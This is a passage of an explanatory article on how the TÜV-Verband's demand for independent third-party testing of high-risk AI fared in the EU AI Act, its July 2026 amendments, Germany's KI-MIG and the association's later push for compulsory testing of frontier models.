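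Independent testing also needs a pass mark, but the draft required only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2022), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, called for lawmakers to turn such vague concepts into verifiable criteria, and for stronger safeguards where providers assess themselves. Without such criteria, each notified body would have to decide how many qualified applicants a recruitment system may wrongly reject, and their answers could differ.

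## What became of the demand in the law and afterwards?

The EU did not adopt the TÜV-Verband's main demand. Under the final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, providers still assess their own stand-alone systems in seven of the eight high-risk areas. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties by a year or more, so as of December 2026 providers do not yet have to do this self-assessment. Since 2023 the association has also asked for outside testing of the most powerful general AI models.

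### The Council and Parliament positions

The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and both kept self-assessment for stand-alone systems. When they began negotiating a common text with the Commission, none of the three institutions was asking for the association's rule.

The Council and Parliament also both wanted to exempt some systems with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk class. The Council would have excluded a system whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have let a provider notify the national authority that its system posed no significant risk, and given the authority three months to respond. In its July 2023 recommendations, the TÜV-Verband called Parliament's version a possible back door and expected authorities to struggle with the deadline. It wanted the Commission to define the critical uses more precisely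 instead.

Both institutions wanted to limit notified bodies' access to source code and training data. The association saw no justification for this, because those bodies already have to protect trade secrets. It supported Parliament's plan to limit certificates to four years, since AI systems change quickly. But it opposed Parliament's idea of giving a presumption of conformity to systems tested in a regulatory sandbox, a trial environment supervised by an authority.

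The two institutions also differed on foundation models. The Council would have left the details to a later Commission act, while Parliament wanted rules in the law itself. The association preferred Parliament's approach but wanted notified bodies to test any model that legislators judged highly critical.

### The 2024 law, demand by demand

The list of product laws, Annex II in the proposal, became Annex I in the final law. The list of stand-alone uses is still Annex III.

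| What the association wanted | Final law of 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A notified body for every high-risk system | Providers assess themselves under points 2 to 8 of Annex III (Article 43(2)) | Not adopted |
| No self-assessment for biometric systems | Providers may still choose it if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications (Article 43(1)) | Not adopted |
| A review of the product laws | No duty to review them, and Article 6(1) keeps the third-party condition | Not adopted |
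| No opt-out for uses in Annex III | An exemption that the provider applies itself (Article 6(3)) | Not adopted |
| A new assessment after a substantial modification | Required by Article 43(4) | Adopted |
| Broad access to source code and data | Access to data where necessary, and to the trained model as a last resort (Annex VII) | Weakened |
| Four-year certificates | Four years for Annex III systems, five for AI in products (Article 44) | Partly adopted |
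| No presumption of conformity from a sandbox | Notified bodies and authorities only take the results into account (Article 57) | Adopted |
| Accreditation as the preferred proof of competence | Still the normal route, with other evidence allowed (Article 29) | As in the 2021 draft |
| Uniform numbers of spot checks | No number set | Not adopted |
| Notified bodies for the most critical foundation models | Providers evaluate their own models, and the Commission can investigate | Not adopted |

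There is no evidence that the association's lobbying caused the outcomes it wanted. The Commission's 2021 draft already required reassessment after a substantial modification, and Parliament had proposed the four-year limit before the association endorsed it.

In 2022, the TÜV-Verband opposed the Czech Council presidency's removal of the reassessment rule. The final law includes the rule, but it does less than the association wanted. After a major change to recruitment software, the provider must repeat the conformity assessment but still carries it out itself.

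The limits on access could affect how well notified bodies can test. The 2021 draft gave them source code on a reasoned request. The final Annex VII instead gives them access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed. This may be more useful, since a neural network's behaviour depends more on its parameters than on its code. However, a notified body may have to complete a lot of paperwork before it can request access.

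The final law also added emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive traits to point 1 of Annex III, alongside remote identification, so providers of these systems also need a notified body unless they fully apply the relevant standards or specifications. But it dropped the Commission's plan for banking supervisors to assess banks' credit-scoring systems. Under the final Article 43(2), banks assess their own.

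### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. It must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly
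- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption could cover software that only finds duplicate job applications but not software that ranks applicants by their personal data.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons before sale, register the system in the EU database and give the documents to an authority on request. Parliament's version would at least have sent each case to an authority. The final conditions are more specific than Parliament's general test of significant risk, and they partly satisfy Kröhnert's 2023 request for clear criteria. But a provider that misjudges them can still sell its system without meeting the high-risk requirements. Requiring a notified body to assess every high-risk system would not have prevented this, because an exempt system does not count as high-risk.

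### The July 2026 amendments

The European Parliament approved the first major changes to the AI Act on 16 June 2026, after reaching agreement with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). The EU adopted them on 8 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes a marked-up text of the law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk duties. They now apply to the stand-alone uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislators justified the delay by the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

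Under a grace period, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the cut-off date may keep selling that model without further certification as long as the design does not change. A significant change to the design triggers all the high-risk duties, including conformity assessment.

Some of the amendments narrow the high-risk class for products. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product also stays outside the class if it needs third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference. This could exclude some of the smart home devices that Kröhnert wanted the law to cover.

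The legislators also rejected the idea that a high-risk classification should automatically require a notified body. Where product law allows it, a manufacturer can still avoid one by applying standards, including standards for the AI requirements. Until those standards exist, more manufacturers need a notified body, so any delay has an effect the association might welcome.

One amendment, which the European Union called a technical correction, strengthens outside assessment. The 2024 version of Article 43(3) gave a product's notified body access to data and models but did not expressly apply the Annex VII rules on quality management systems. The amended version requires an assessment of the provider's quality management system and applies the rules on later audits. In 2022, the association had named that system as one of the things outsiders most needed to check.

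Machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The change does not remove outside testing, because the 2023 machinery regulation already requires a notified body for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. TÜV-Verband had hoped a review of the product laws would lead to this kind of requirement, but the Commission had proposed that regulation in April 2021, before the association published its statement.

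The TÜV-Verband had wanted less change. At the start of the 2026 Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, it called for swift implementation of the AI Act and a uniform framework for industrial AI, according to Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026). Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), also lists workable procedures for designating notified bodies among its aims, a matter of interest to its own members.

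### Notified bodies and the German law

The amended law makes designation simpler. Where a product law provides for it, a testing organisation can file one application and go through one assessment under both that law and the AI Act. An organisation designated under several product laws needs to apply only once for AI. A new list of codes shows which products and AI technologies each organisation is competent to assess.

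It is unclear how many bodies member states had designated for AI by December 2026. The need for such bodies is smaller than it would have been under the association's proposal, because the codes for Annex III cover only biometric systems. The EU relies at first on existing notified bodies for AI in products. Those that meet certain requirements on independence and competence may already assess high-risk AI, but must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

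This arrangement may leave a gap, because the explanatory recitals give existing bodies this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and that period ends about six months before the product duties begin. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying. If national authorities process the applications slowly, manufacturers could find too few designated bodies just as they start to need them. Bitkom warned of this bottleneck in 2021.

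Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, divides supervision among national authorities. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, the financial regulator BaFin is responsible for AI directly connected with the regulated business of banks and other firms it supervises. BaFin can therefore examine a bank's credit-scoring system, but the bank carries out the conformity assessment. The government's 2025 draft made the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy and telecoms networks, the main authority for AI.

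TÜV-Verband asked for efficient supervision and for legal and planning certainty for notified bodies in *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2025), another lobby register entry. Germany could not have used the KI-MIG to meet the association's older demand, because the AI Act is an EU regulation that applies directly, so a member state can't add a compulsory outside check for recruitment software.

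### The dispute over medical devices

As of December 2026, medical devices are still in Section A of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements will apply to them directly. A year earlier, the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a reform of medical device law, which would put them in the same position as machinery.

Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, though a committee vote does not change the law. The TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients, and accused the committee of missing a chance to improve safety.

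Device law already requires a notified body to assess many medical devices, so moving them to Section B would not in itself end outside assessment, but it would affect what that body has to check. The AI Act's specific rules on training data, logging and human oversight would apply to medical devices only once the EU wrote them into device law. For machinery, the legislators set a deadline for equivalent rules. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer part of the association's objection, though not its complaint about fewer independent tests.

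Supporters of the move can point to the overlap between two sets of rules, which is the reason the legislators gave for moving machinery. The association itself warned in 2023 against overlapping or contradictory requirements, using medical device law as its example, but it wanted a rule to resolve such conflicts rather than an exemption. It has a direct interest in the reform because its members certify medical devices as part of their business.

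### From high-risk systems to frontier models

On 21 September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory testing of "frontier models", the most powerful general AI models, before release. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, pointed to recent security incidents involving new models. The association also wanted stronger market surveillance, more resources for the EU's AI Office and for an AI safety institute in Berlin, and international agreements that lead to binding safety rules.

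The TÜV-Verband's position now goes further than it did in 2023, when the association left legislators to decide whether any foundation models were critical enough for outside testing. It wanted notified bodies to do that testing then, but would now accept public authorities or independent organisations working on the state's behalf. If the state also chose and paid those organisations, developers could no longer look for a lenient one.

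The AI Act already requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But the law does not require an outside body to approve a model before release.

In their joint white paper, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, TÜV-Verband and its TÜV AI.Lab say they want Germany and Europe to build their own capacity to judge models, including those developed elsewhere. According to *Frontier-KI*, a November 2026 summary in the trade magazine *manage it*, testers would examine a model's abilities and safeguards, along with the conditions in which people use it, during development, before release and in use. Independent testing organisations would contribute their sector knowledge for AI in industrial plants,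 transport and energy supply. TÜV companies have long experience in these fields, so the plan would also create work for them.

### What the TÜV companies sell

TÜV companies do not need a legal mandate to test AI. TÜV Saarland (2025) advertises a seal for "tested AI applications" and promises customers that the seal will strengthen trust in their products. TÜV AI.Lab helped develop a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI, which VDE's *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025) presented in November 2025. Its partners were the standards and testing organisation VDE, the consultancy PwC Germany, a Fraunhofer institute and the AI Quality & Testing Hub, which the state of Hesse and VDE had founded in partnership with the TÜV-Verband.

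The TÜV organisations' first joint certification programme starts regular operation in 2027. Customers can choose among three modules, AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance. The evidence they must supply depends on the system's use and risk. The TÜV-Verband named the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege as pilot partners.

The association launched the programme with another of its own surveys, in which 73 percent of respondents considered voluntary AI certification important. About 55 percent trusted independent testing organisations to test AI reliably, while only 6 percent trusted the manufacturers. This difference in trust fits the association's case against self-assessment, but people who trust outside testers more may still not want the law to require outside testing.

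A TÜV certificate from the programme does not replace the AI Act's conformity assessment or create a presumption of conformity. A recruitment software company may buy one to reassure customers or to find faults before its own assessment, which it will have to carry out for any new high-risk system from 2 December 2027.
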